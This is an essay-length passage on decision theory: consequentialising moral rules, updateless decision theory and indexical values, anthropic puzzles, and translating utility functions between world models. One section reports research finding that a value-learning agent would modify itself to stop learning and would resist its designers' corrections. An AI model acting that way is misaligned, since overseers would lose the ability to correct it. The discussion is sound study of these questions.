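Suppose a moral rule forbids killing one person even to prevent someone else from killing two. If Ann kills one person, Ben will kill nobody, but if she refrains, he will kill two. If every killing counts as −1, killing scores −1 and refraining scores −2, so Ann should kill. Making every killing count for more doesn't change this, because both totals grow in proportion. But if a killing by Ann counts as −3 and a killing by anyone else as −1, killing scores −3 and refraining scores −2, which agrees with the rule.

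But Ben is bound by the same ban. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, considers what different agents should do when faced with the same possible worlds. If Ben could choose between the world where Ann kills one person and the world where he kills two, the ban would require him to choose the first. Ann's ranking puts the second world higher, so Ben needs a ranking of his own, in which his killings, rather than Ann's, count as −3.

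Suppose instead that Ann expects to give in to a gang's threats tomorrow and kill two people, unless she kills one person today. If each of her killings counts as −3, killing today scores −3 and refraining scores −6, so killing today ranks higher. To respect the ban, she has to give extra weight to what she does *now*. Tomorrow the ban will apply to tomorrow's killings, so she will have to give the extra weight to those instead.

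| Whose ranking, and when | Ann kills one today | Ben kills two today | Ann kills two tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, today | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| Ben, today | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| Ann, tomorrow | −1 | −2 | −6 |

Ann could avoid changing her ranking overnight if she permanently counted each day's killings as more than twice as bad as the next day's. But then a killing today would be over a thousand times as bad as one ten days later, which nobody who accepts the ban believes. It is more natural to index the ranking to the agent and the time. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, considers even this a drawback, since the theory must assign very different values to acts that are otherwise morally alike. Indexing also qualifies the commenter's reassurance about histories, because Ann's description of a history can stay the same from one day to the next while its value to her changes.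 Her utility function must therefore take the evaluator and the time of evaluation as inputs. This is awkward for updateless decision theory, whose agent settles on a policy before it has observed where or when it is.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. With a weight of 3, Ann should kill one person to prevent Ben from killing four. A larger weight only raises that number, unless the total badness of other people's killings levels off as their number grows. Schroeder notes that the consequentialiser can make the ban absolute by assigning infinite disvalue to the agent's own violations. But then no ordinary benefit could compensate for even the smallest chance that Ann kills someone, so she can't drive to work if fatal accidents count as killings. Such preferences violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition.

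### Rules that resist

Brown proves that a moral theory can be consequentialised, in the sense of maximising exactly one complete ranking of worlds, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: what is permitted depends on which worlds are available, and not on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: at least one option is always permitted.
- *Dominance*: if x is permitted and y is forbidden when both are available, then y is never permitted when x is available.

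The ban on killing violates agent neutrality. Brown considers repairing this by ranking pairs of a world and a person, but argues that the repair fails because too many such rankings fit the ban. No choice depends on how a world centred on Ann compares with a world centred on Ben, so we can rearrange those comparisons freely, and there is no longer a single "good" that everyone should maximise. This is a problem for a moral theorist who wants to say what the good is, but much less of one for Ann, who only wants to carry over her own values and never has to choose as Ben.

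The other two conditions can cause trouble for a single person. If someone's rule is never to break a promise, and she has made two promises that she can't both keep, all her options are forbidden. But a complete ranking of finitely many options always has a best one, which would be permitted. Martin Peterson has suggested a circular ranking, in which every option is worse than some other option. Utilities can't represent such a ranking, because no set of numbers can be ordered in a circle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier answers that a moral theory with such dilemmas isn't plausible.

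Brown's example of a failure of dominance is a rule that accepts any option with at least 80% of the well-being available in the best one. If an agent following this rule is offered worlds with 100, 80 and 120 units of well-being, it may choose 100 or 120 but not 80, because the threshold is 96. If we replace the 120 with 60, the threshold falls to 80, and the agent may choose either 100 or 80. No fixed ranking can reproduce this, because the first case requires 100 to rank above 80 and the second requires them to be tied. We could describe the outcomes more finely, for example as "80 units when 120 were available", much as Pettigrew distinguished having nothing from having nothing after turning down a guaranteed $40. But every new set of options would then contain new outcomes, and we could not infer their utilities from the agent's old choices.

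A ranking that reproduces every verdict may still omit the reasons for them. Schroeder cites Frances Kamm's view that we may not kill one person to save others because persons are inviolable. Inviolability is a status that people have whatever anyone does to them, so penalising violations is not the same as valuing inviolability. Defenders of consequentialising reply that an agent's ranking can be based on the value of the potential victim. That may be a good answer to the moral objection, but the agent would have to carry over the reasoning as well as the ranking.

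The reasons behind a preference matter most when circumstances change. Sotala gives the example of American law, which once held that a landowner controlled the space above his land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, this meant that a flight across the country trespassed repeatedly. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because it did landowners little harm and made a new kind of travel possible. Someone who knew only that "trespass above one's land" ranked near the bottom could not have worked out that the change would seem acceptable.

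### Habitual and planned choice in the laboratory

Dai's worry would be more pressing if habits and forecasts were separate systems with separate contents. Psychologists have looked for such a separation by changing the value of a reward after an animal has learned to work for it. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets repellent by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. He then let the rats press the lever without giving them any pellets, so that they couldn't learn anything new about the results. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed less than rats whose pellets had not been spoiled, but rats that had made 500 pressed about as often. The usual interpretation is that the first group acted on a forecast of what pressing would bring, while the second acted out of habit.

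In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised a two-step task for people. A participant first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B does the reverse. On the second screen, the participant chooses between two more symbols, whose chances of paying money drift slowly over time. Suppose someone chooses A, gets the less likely blue screen, and wins. A habit learner will tend to choose A again because a win followed it, whereas a planner will switch to B because B is more likely to lead to the blue screen.

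On average, the 17 participants tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but whether they did so also depended on which route they had taken. Daw and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods. In the participants' brain scans, a signal in the ventral striatum that researchers had associated with habit learning reflected both kinds of calculation.

Critics have questioned both halves of this result. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that habits tied to sufficiently rich cues can look like planning in this kind of task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that people who plan with a mistaken idea of the task can look like a mixture of planners and habit learners. When Feher da Silva and Hare explained the task more thoroughly, their participants' choices were almost entirely planned. Sanne de Wit and colleagues also reported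 in 2018 that they had tried and failed five times to reproduce the effect of long training in humans.

If human habits resemble those of Adams's overtrained rats, the Sunday visitor loses very little by dropping her habit. The rats kept working for pellets they no longer wanted, so their habit reflected what had once been worth doing. But the experimenters decided in advance what the reward was. In the two-step task, people use both methods to win money, and the methods differ only in how the chances of winning are estimated. Such an experiment can show that two methods of choosing are distinct, but it can't detect something that a person values in her habits and leaves out of her plans. These experiments also don't test promises or friendship.

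On Sotala's own account, habits are more likely to count as values. He suggests that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which people have been rewarded before, and that people come to value those situations for their own sake. If so, the visitor's attachment to her Sunday visits could be a genuine value even if it began because past visits were rewarding. But Sotala would not count every habit. Wanting and liking depend on different brain processes, and he tentatively gives priority to liking, because wanting without liking may be no more than a compulsion. On this view, whether her habit reflects a value depends partly on whether she enjoys the visits or only feels compelled to make them.

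### What coherence arguments leave open

A person who chooses by several methods will sometimes contradict herself, and decision theorists argue that she should stop. Suppose the traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. If she holds a ticket to Amsterdam, she will pay a dollar to exchange it for Bangkok, another to exchange that for Cardiff, and a third to get Amsterdam back. She has paid three dollars to end up with the ticket she started with, and a dealer can repeat the process. This is called a *money pump*, and an agent whose preferences satisfy the conditions for an expected-utility function is not vulnerable to it.

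The traveller can escape the money pump by reversing any one of her three preferences. This gives her three possible rankings: Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam; Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff; or Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok. Each city comes first in one ranking and last in another. All three rankings protect her equally well, so the money pump gives her no reason to choose one over the others.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, posted on LessWrong in 2024, proposes changing as few preferences as possible. This often narrows the options, but here the three repairs tie. Knowing how strongly she holds each preference might break the tie. Even then, the right repair depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of preferences, as *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones* acknowledges. For preferences over lotteries, such as those of Allais's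 subjects, the 2024 post found no satisfactory method. One of its two representations couldn't express common human inconsistencies. The other could, but the post gave no procedure for resolving them.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They also argue that a rational agent doesn't need a single utility function and can avoid exploitation without one. The traveller, for instance, could remember that she began with a ticket to Amsterdam and refuse to pay to get it back.

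Rohin Shah raises a related concern in the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises research on AI safety. An AI system that follows norms can be described as maximising some utility function, but describing it this way can lead people to think that a slight error in the function would be disastrous. Shah would rather build the desirable behaviour into the way the system reasons. Dai replied to the newsletter that his upgrade problem must also arise for an AI that learns values from people, especially if they have non-consequentialist values.

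The Sunday visitor could keep her promises and friendships as they are and use forecasts where these give her no guidance. A commenter under Dai's post favoured something similar for humanity. He doubted that people could formulate their goals well enough for a formal decision theory, even with centuries of work, and suggested that they could instead keep extending the range of decisions they can make reasonably.

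## Values about oneself under updateless decision theory

Ann's ban on killing needed a ranking that changed with the person doing the ranking and with the day, and many ordinary wishes need one too. Someone who wants to be happy, or wants her headache to stop now, has an *indexical value*, one that refers to "me", "here" or "now". Causal and evidential decision theory can use such values because their agents choose based on what they have learned about who and where they are. Updateless decision theory can't, so someone who adopts it has to turn her indexical values into something else.

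### Why the theory ranks whole worlds

In the updateless formula, the utility function takes only a complete history of the world as input. Such a history can describe everything that happens to everyone without specifying which person the agent is. Dai says in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that the theory assumes indexical values away through the "type signature" of its utility function, meaning the kind of input the function accepts. Since people do seem to have indexical values, he lists how to handle them as an open problem.

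The restriction arises because the agent chooses a policy before making any observation. A world may contain several copies of the agent who will receive the same inputs. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says "You're all your copies at once," meaning that the policy determines what all of them do.

Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* gives a further reason for ranking whole worlds. Expected utility theory lets an agent evaluate an option's outcome in one state without considering the others, because only one state is actual. But suppose there is a copy of her in each of two rooms, and she doesn't know which room she is in. Both rooms are actual, so what happens in one may affect how much she cares about what happens in the other. If each copy can have a novel or an atlas, and she would like them to own one of each between them, she can't put a value on a novel in the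 first room until she knows which book is in the second.

A fixed utility function over worlds can still give special weight to one person. For example, it could count only what happens to the woman born in a certain hospital at a certain minute. But the function has to specify her by description, and the weight can't shift to someone else when the agent learns more about her own identity.

### One cake for two copies

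Suppose a machine copies Clara in her sleep. One Clara wakes in a red room and the other in a blue room. There is one cake, and each wants it for herself. Their wishes have the same wording but conflict. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares such agents to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries.

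| Wish | Red-room Clara gets the cake | Blue-room Clara gets the cake |
|---|---|---|
| "I get the cake", in the red room | 1 | 0 |
| "I get the cake", in the blue room | 0 | 1 |
| "The red-room copy gets the cake", in either room | 1 | 0 |
| "One of the copies gets the cake", in either room | 1 | 1 |

No single ranking of the two worlds fits both of the first two rows. To use updateless theory, Clara has to replace the word "I" in her preferences. If she replaces it with "the copy in the red room", both Claras want that copy to have the cake, and the one in the blue room hands it over. If she counts the copies equally, neither cares which one eats it. Either way, the two now share a goal, so they no longer conflict.

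It is doubtful that Clara has carried her value over. If the new function names the red-room copy, that copy loses nothing. But the blue-room copy wanted the cake just as much and now helps someone else get it, so her value seems to have been replaced. Counting the copies equally is fairer, but it drops the preference for eating the cake oneself, which was all Clara originally wanted. Her past choices don't show which rewritten wish is right. Before the copying, "I", "the woman who will wake in the red room" and "anyone who is a copy of me" all referred to the same person, so every version fits everything she had done. A theory of personal identity might say which copy is the original Clara, but the other copy would still want the cake.

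In *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai 2011), Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives, works like this.
- It has a fixed utility function over worlds that contains a detailed description of the agent itself.
- It has a utility function over worlds that changes. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

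Dai thought people can't start out with the fixed function, because nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. A commenter replied that a pointer would be enough, just as a memory address refers to data on a computer without describing them. A pointer explains ordinary selfishness well, but a machine that copies Clara also copies the pointer. Each pointer then refers to the Clara who contains it, so it has the same problem as the word "I".

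A comment under Dai's post illustrates another problem for agents that value only their own perceptions. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other copy. If the egoist thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, a policy of giving the pleasure away is worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and a policy of keeping it is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. She therefore hopes that the chooser will be generous, but the chooser will know which copy she is and will keep the pleasure. If the egoist could redesign herself before the copying, she would choose to become a different kind of agent.

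Dai asks whether we should freeze our selfish values or rewind them. An AI whose concern had narrowed with each observation would freeze its current values, because that is the best way to satisfy them. A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and go back to the values she had before it. If she goes back to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. If each of Clara's copies freezes her values after seeing the colour of her room, one copy's utility function refers to the red-room copy and the other's refers to the blue-room copy, so they go on fighting over the cake. If they rewind to before they woke, they share a goal. Dai draws no conclusion, and he leaves open a third possibility, keeping the old decision theory because one values not having too alien a way of deciding.

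Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, sees less of a dilemma. In a comment on Dai's 2023 post, she compares disagreement between copies to that between an impatient person's present and future selves. She thinks it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, and that rational agents should resolve such conflicts by internal negotiation. This is good advice for Clara the night before, but less obviously so for the blue-room copy, who never made the commitment and wants the cake now.

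### Paying after the coin has landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) raises the same problem without any copies. A predictor tosses a coin. After tails it asks for $100, and after heads it gives $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have paid after tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. But someone who has seen tails and cares only about what can still happen would lose $100 by paying and gain nothing.

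Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The predictor never comes back, and the agent could not have committed in advance, because she first heard of the game after the toss. He also stipulated that the coin lands tails in practically every branch of the quantum multiverse, so she can't justify paying by pointing to another version of herself who gets the money.

This dispute is about values as well as decision rules. "What can still happen" is an indexical phrase, because it depends on what has already happened to the person using it. A utility function over whole worlds can't express a concern for what can still happen, because it values $10,000 in the heads world as highly after the toss as before it. Someone who becomes updateless and goes on "wanting money" therefore gives up real money for the sake of a world she knows isn't actual, which her old self would probably not have called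 wanting money.

One of Nesov's commenters defended paying by imagining that the predictor instead says, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." The commenter argued that anyone who heard this would wish they were the sort of person who pays, and that the way to be that sort of person is to pay when asked. Another commenter objected that the coin has already landed, so being that sort of person no longer gives any chance of winning the prize.

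A third told a story in which your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery. The ticket loses, and Bob would like his money back. Several people would repay him. But Bob is a friend who may do you another favour, so you have an ordinary causal reason to pay him that you don't have with Nesov's predictor.

A symmetrical version of the game makes a better case for paying. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An updateless agent always gains $9,900. A causal agent reasons each time that handing over $100 won't affect the prediction, so she always gains nothing. This gives an agent a strong reason to want to care about unrealised possibilities, but it isn't evidence that she already cared about them.

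An updateless agent also needs to decide how much weight to give each unrealised possibility. One commenter imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the first. If p is the prior probability of meeting the second being rather than the first, paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An agent who never updates has to keep the second being in her calculation even after the first one appears.

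### Sleeping Beauty's coupon

Armstrong applied updateless reasoning to a puzzle about belief. Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the wakings apart. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin was fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because heads accounts for only one of the three possible wakings.

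Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* is updateless decision theory adapted to such cases, and it doesn't use either answer. It asks what Beauty should pay for a coupon that is worth £1 if the coin landed tails, when the experimenters offer her one at every waking. On Sunday she can choose a policy for all her wakings, using only the coin's probability of ½ and the fact that she will decide the same way each time. If the price is x and she adds up the gains from all her wakings, the policy of buying is worth

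½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If she averages over the wakings in each world, buying is worth

½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

and she should pay no more than 1/2. We would expect a price of 2/3 from a thirder and 1/2 from a halfer, but here both prices come from the same beliefs.

The most a selfish Beauty would pay is either 1/2 or 2/3, depending on which of two kinds of selfishness Armstrong describes she has. Suppose there is no Beauty on Sunday. After tails, the experimenters create both Beauty and an identical person called Snow White. After heads, they create one of the two, with equal chances. A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body, so she gives no value to a world with only Snow White in it. Buying at price x is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x), which is positive when x is below 2/3. A psychologically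 selfish Beauty also cares about Snow White when Snow White is the only one who exists. This changes the zero to −x and lowers the maximum price to 1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept. His argument about selfish agents also needs a principle that treats the copies' decisions as linked, and a causal decision theorist might reject the principle for that reason.

Averaging also causes difficulties, because Beauty's top price then depends on how many people she cares about outside the experiment. Including one such person in the average raises her price from 50 pence to about 57, and the price approaches 67 as the number of outsiders grows.

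*Reply to Stuart on anthropics* objects to replacing a selfish goal with an average. In its example, a child can choose a small piece of chocolate or a big cake, but he will receive the cake only if he is an only child. A coin toss decided whether his parents had one child or three. If he switches to caring about the average in each possible family, he should choose the cake when it is worth more than two pieces of chocolate. The post argues that his choice should be the same if both families exist, as they might if the coin were quantum. But if he then averages over all four children, the cake has to be worth more than four pieces.

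These cases also show that Beauty's choices reveal little about her, because whether she buys a coupon depends on at least three things: how likely she thinks tails is when she wakes, whether she treats her choice as linked to her choice at the other waking, and what she values.

| Probability of tails on waking | Treats choices as linked | What she values | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | No | Gain at this waking | 1/2 |
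| 2/3 | No | Gain at this waking | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | Yes | Average gain | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Yes | Total gain | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Yes | Average gain | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Yes | Total gain | 4/5 |

Three of the six Beauties will pay up to 2/3. Armstrong notes that an evidential agent with a halfer's beliefs generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent with a thirder's, so we can't infer an agent's beliefs or decision theory from behaviour alone. A causal Beauty who converts to updateless decision theory can keep her betting habits by valuing the total if she used to pay up to 2/3, or the average if she used to pay up to 1/2. But a thirder may object that she paid 2/3 because tails was more likely, and that she had no view about totals. Most people have no such betting habits to preserve.

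Dai's 2023 post lists another open problem. If different approaches to such puzzles are really different preferences, it is unclear where those preferences come from. In the comments, he adds that updateless decision theory converts these puzzles into ethical problems, and that "we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems".

### Who judges the switch

One way to evaluate a new decision theory is to ask whether an agent who follows the old one would choose it for her successor. A causal agent who expects to meet predictors would want her successor to pay after tails and to take one box if the predictors haven't examined her yet, because the redesign will then cause them to predict cooperation. She gains nothing by changing how her successor responds to predictions already made, so she would build one that is updateless about future predictions but still takes both boxes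 from a predictor that studied her last week. She would not choose full updateless decision theory, because it takes one box in that case too.

She may even have a reason not to convert. Dai imagines a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who can't be told apart and are paired at random for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If 90% of the population is updateless and cooperates, and the rest defect, the updateless agents average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and the causal agents average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Some commenters thought this was no special problem for updateless theory, since defecting is always advantageous when others expect you to act as they do. Dai answered that nobody in his example is deceived about how many causal agents there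 are, and that the example removes a major argument for updateless theory, namely that agents of other kinds would want to adopt it.

People also disagree about whether to judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recalls the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. A man who would expose a blackmailer even if doing so ruined him is less likely to be blackmailed, but this doesn't make it rational to ruin himself once someone threatens him. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests describing the same recommendations as cooperation with one's past self. This would let a selfish person keep her indexical values and pay the $100 much as she might keep a promise. In Nesov's case, however, her past self had never heard of the game and made no promise.

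In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared three kinds of agent to find out when an agent that can rewrite its own utility function will leave it unchanged. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then, so it has an incentive to adopt one that gives everything the highest score. An *ignorant* agent judges by its current function but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change its behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent judges by its current function and foresees the effects of modifying itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, all the policies it adopts later will also serve its original utility function. If a chess program of this kind found a bug that let it set its own utility to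 the maximum, it wouldn't use the bug, because a successor whose utility was always at the maximum would win fewer games.

This supports the natural advice to judge a new decision theory by one's present values. But each agent in this model has a single stream of actions and perceptions, and its utility function evaluates that stream. When the machine copies Clara, one stream becomes two, and the advice doesn't determine which of them she should count. Stability doesn't settle this either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch conditions under which expected-utility maximisers, including several updateless ones, keep their properties over time. Clara could be stable in this sense whether she permanently favoured the red-room copy or permanently counted both.

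### Values the agent has not learned yet

Everitt and colleagues point out that if a realistic agent's utility function changes as it learns what to value, the agent will want to modify itself to stop learning, because any later function would be worse by the standard of its present one. It will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake. Updateless theory seems to offer a remedy, since an agent could decide how to treat its future values before finding out what they are.

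A commenter on Dai's 2023 post proposed this. In the commenter's example, an agent has just woken up with its utility function in a sealed envelope in front of it. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every other agent that has ever been in this position. The commenter thought this would probably increase total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility. An agent that had made this commitment wouldn't kill a sleeping agent to steal five dollars.

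The same reasoning can apply to values that a single agent might have had. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the envelope tells an agent to value gardens or concerts. After the agent opens it and reads "gardens", a reliable predictor asks it to give up one garden. The predictor says that if the envelope had said "concerts", it would have provided a hundred concerts, as long as it expected the agent to give up the garden after reading "gardens". This is counterfactual mugging with values in place of money. Giving up the garden seems like an excellent policy before the envelope is opened, but once the agent has read "gardens", it has no interest in concerts.

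An updateless agent could have either of two utility functions here. The first evaluates each world by the letter that the agent finds in that world. Under this function, the agent should give up the garden if a hundred concerts in one world matter more than a garden in the other. The letters don't fix this exchange rate, so the agent has to supply it. The second function evaluates every world by its gardens, so the agent should refuse. Updateless decision theory is compatible with both functions and doesn't determine which one the agent should use. The first makes more sense if the agent regards the letter as information about what it wanted all along, such as the happiness of its owner, who might like gardens or concerts. The second makes more sense if the letter gave the agent a new goal and it now cares about gardens for their own sake.

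It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. If it bargained with a version of itself for every set of values it could have had, some versions would hate gardens and others would love them, and their demands might cancel out.

This leads to the objection that updateless theory needs a finished utility function before it can evaluate any policy, and people don't have one. A defender can reply that the function could refer to the result of some learning process, such as what the person would conclude after thinking about ethics for a long time. The theory would then treat her conclusions like any other observation. But she would have to fix the learning process at the start, whereas real people also change their minds about how to think about ethics. A fifteen-year-old who had to specify the process might well leave out the experiences that would teach her most.

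### Cooperation with agents elsewhere

A change of decision theory can also change what someone works for without changing what she ultimately values. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) supposes that the universe, or a multiverse, is so large that it contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. We can't affect or communicate with them, but if they reason as we do, our decision to promote their values is evidence that they are promoting ours. Armstrong relies on a similar idea, which Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*, when he assumes that identical copies will cooperate.

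Suppose one agent values art and a distant one values wildlife. Each can produce either one unit of what she values or three units of what the other values, so each gets one unit if both serve their own values and three if both serve the other's. If the first agent follows causal decision theory, she makes art, because nothing she does will affect the distant agent. If she follows evidential decision theory, and her decision to protect wildlife raises by d the probability that the other makes art, she gives up one unit of art and expects to gain 3d units. She should therefore protect wildlife if d is more than 1/3.

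She still cares about art and values wildlife only as a means, as the stroller values an umbrella, though someone watching her might conclude that she had stopped caring about art. Oesterheld proposes that agents in this position should act on a compromise between the values of everyone who reasons this way, while keeping their own final values.

Causal decision theorists reject the proposal outright because one's choice has no effect on what the distant agents do. Evidential decision theorists may doubt that the correlation is strong enough, since small differences in how two people think could make one person's choice poor evidence about the other's. Supporters reply that weak correlations with a very large number of agents can add up.

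It is also hard to know what distant agents value, and harder to say what a fair compromise would be. Armstrong acknowledges in his own theory that agents who aren't identical may disagree about who should get most of the gains, so cooperation turns into a negotiation. He assumes that there is some agreed way to settle it, but here the parties can't talk to each other, and their utilities have no common scale.

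The proposal also doesn't benefit people who don't care what happens that far away. The red-room Clara who wants the cake for herself gains nothing from what happens in another galaxy. If she had rewritten her wish to count every copy of her equally, she would gain whenever a distant copy ate well, so she would have a reason to join the compromise.

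## Translating a utility function from one model of the world to another

Updateless decision theory assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which nobody can describe completely. In practice, people and machines use models that leave almost everything out. When an agent moves to a more detailed model, an old description may cover several situations that the agent can now tell apart, and the agent has to work out what each is worth.

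### The value of owning a car

Savage called a simplified model a *small world*, while the *grand world* contains everything the agent might care about. *Making decisions in large worlds* repeats his explanation that you can always look before you leap in a small world, but that a large one has bridges you can't cross until you come to them. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world, as Binmore recalls in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017).

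An outcome in a small world is usually still uncertain in the grand world. Suppose Nora is comparing job offers, one of which comes with a car. A car with fuel is worth 14 to her and a car without fuel is worth 2, and she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the tank has fuel in it. She can then treat "owning a car" as a single outcome with a utility of

⅔ × 14 + ⅓ × 2 = 10

and compare the jobs without thinking about fuel again. This works only if the choice she faces has no bearing on the fuel. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, makes a similar point about lotteries, whose prizes are typically uncertain prospects in the grand world, and says that the draw must be statistically independent of them. If the organisers of a raffle fill the tank only when an even-numbered ticket wins, the car is worth 14 to the holder of an even ticket and 2 to the holder of an odd one. Grant and Quiggin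 (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for general conditions under which a limited model is good enough for a given decision.

The shortcut also depends on the decision rule. Expected utility gives the same answer whether Nora groups the possibilities or lists them all, but Buchak's risk-weighted rule may not. Suppose r(p) = p² and Nora can flip a coin for either the car or a bus pass worth 8. If she values the car first, she gets 2 + (⅔)² × 12 = 7.33, and the flip is then worth 7.33 + (½)² × 0.67 = 7.5. If she lists all three final outcomes, the flip is worth 2 + (⅚)² × 6 + (⅓)² × 6 = 6.83. If the alternative were something worth 7 for certain, she would take the flip using the first method and refuse it using the second. Someone who follows Buchak's rule therefore has to choose a level of detail before calculating.

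An expected-utility maximiser can easily work out the value of a coarse outcome from the values of the finer outcomes it covers, but an ontological crisis requires the reverse. Suppose Nora's old model contained only "owning a car", with a utility of 10, and she has just learned that cars need fuel. Any pair of values for a car with fuel and a car without fuel is consistent with her old utility function if it averages to 10.

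| With fuel | Without fuel | Owning a car, if the chance of fuel is 2/3 | Owning a car, if it is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 10.5 |

The old value of 10 is consistent with each of these rows, but the rows imply different choices as soon as the chance of fuel changes. If the first row describes Nora, her 10 already reflected an estimate of the chance of fuel, and she would overvalue the car by 2 if she kept that number after the chance fell to a half.

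There may also be no right row for her to find. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) treats small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgments of probability and utility. If Nora's old model worked that way, she may have had no view about empty cars until she thought of one, and the 14 and the 2 would be new judgments.

### Matching two models by what they predict

A method de Blanc proposed in 2011 translates the utility function automatically. It starts with an old model O₀, for which programmers have specified a utility function U, and a new model O₁ that describes the agent's surroundings more accurately. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent takes an action x, and the model moves from its previous state to the next with a probability given by a matrix Tˣ. The next state determines the probability of each sensor reading, which is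 given by a matrix A. Both models have the same actions and possible readings, so the method can use these to match the models.

The *translation map* φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The new utility function, written U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

(U∘φ)(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U(old state)

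De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labelled. It should match models with identical structure exactly, and models with nearly identical structure almost exactly. He therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse despite the notation. The two maps are good if each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x will do in the new model, the agent can translate its present state into the old model, apply the old model's transition for x, and translate the result back. The outcome, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to the new model's prediction, T₁ˣ. The old model's sensor predictions, after translation, should also be close to the new model's, and both conditions should hold in the other direction.

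"Close" here means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q), which measures how badly the probabilities Q approximate the true probabilities P. The method chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree. These terms follow the paper's prose.)

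The paper's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thought that it should still go to the right end, or just possibly stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. His program adjusted φ and φ⁻¹ by small improvements from random starting values. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

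| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

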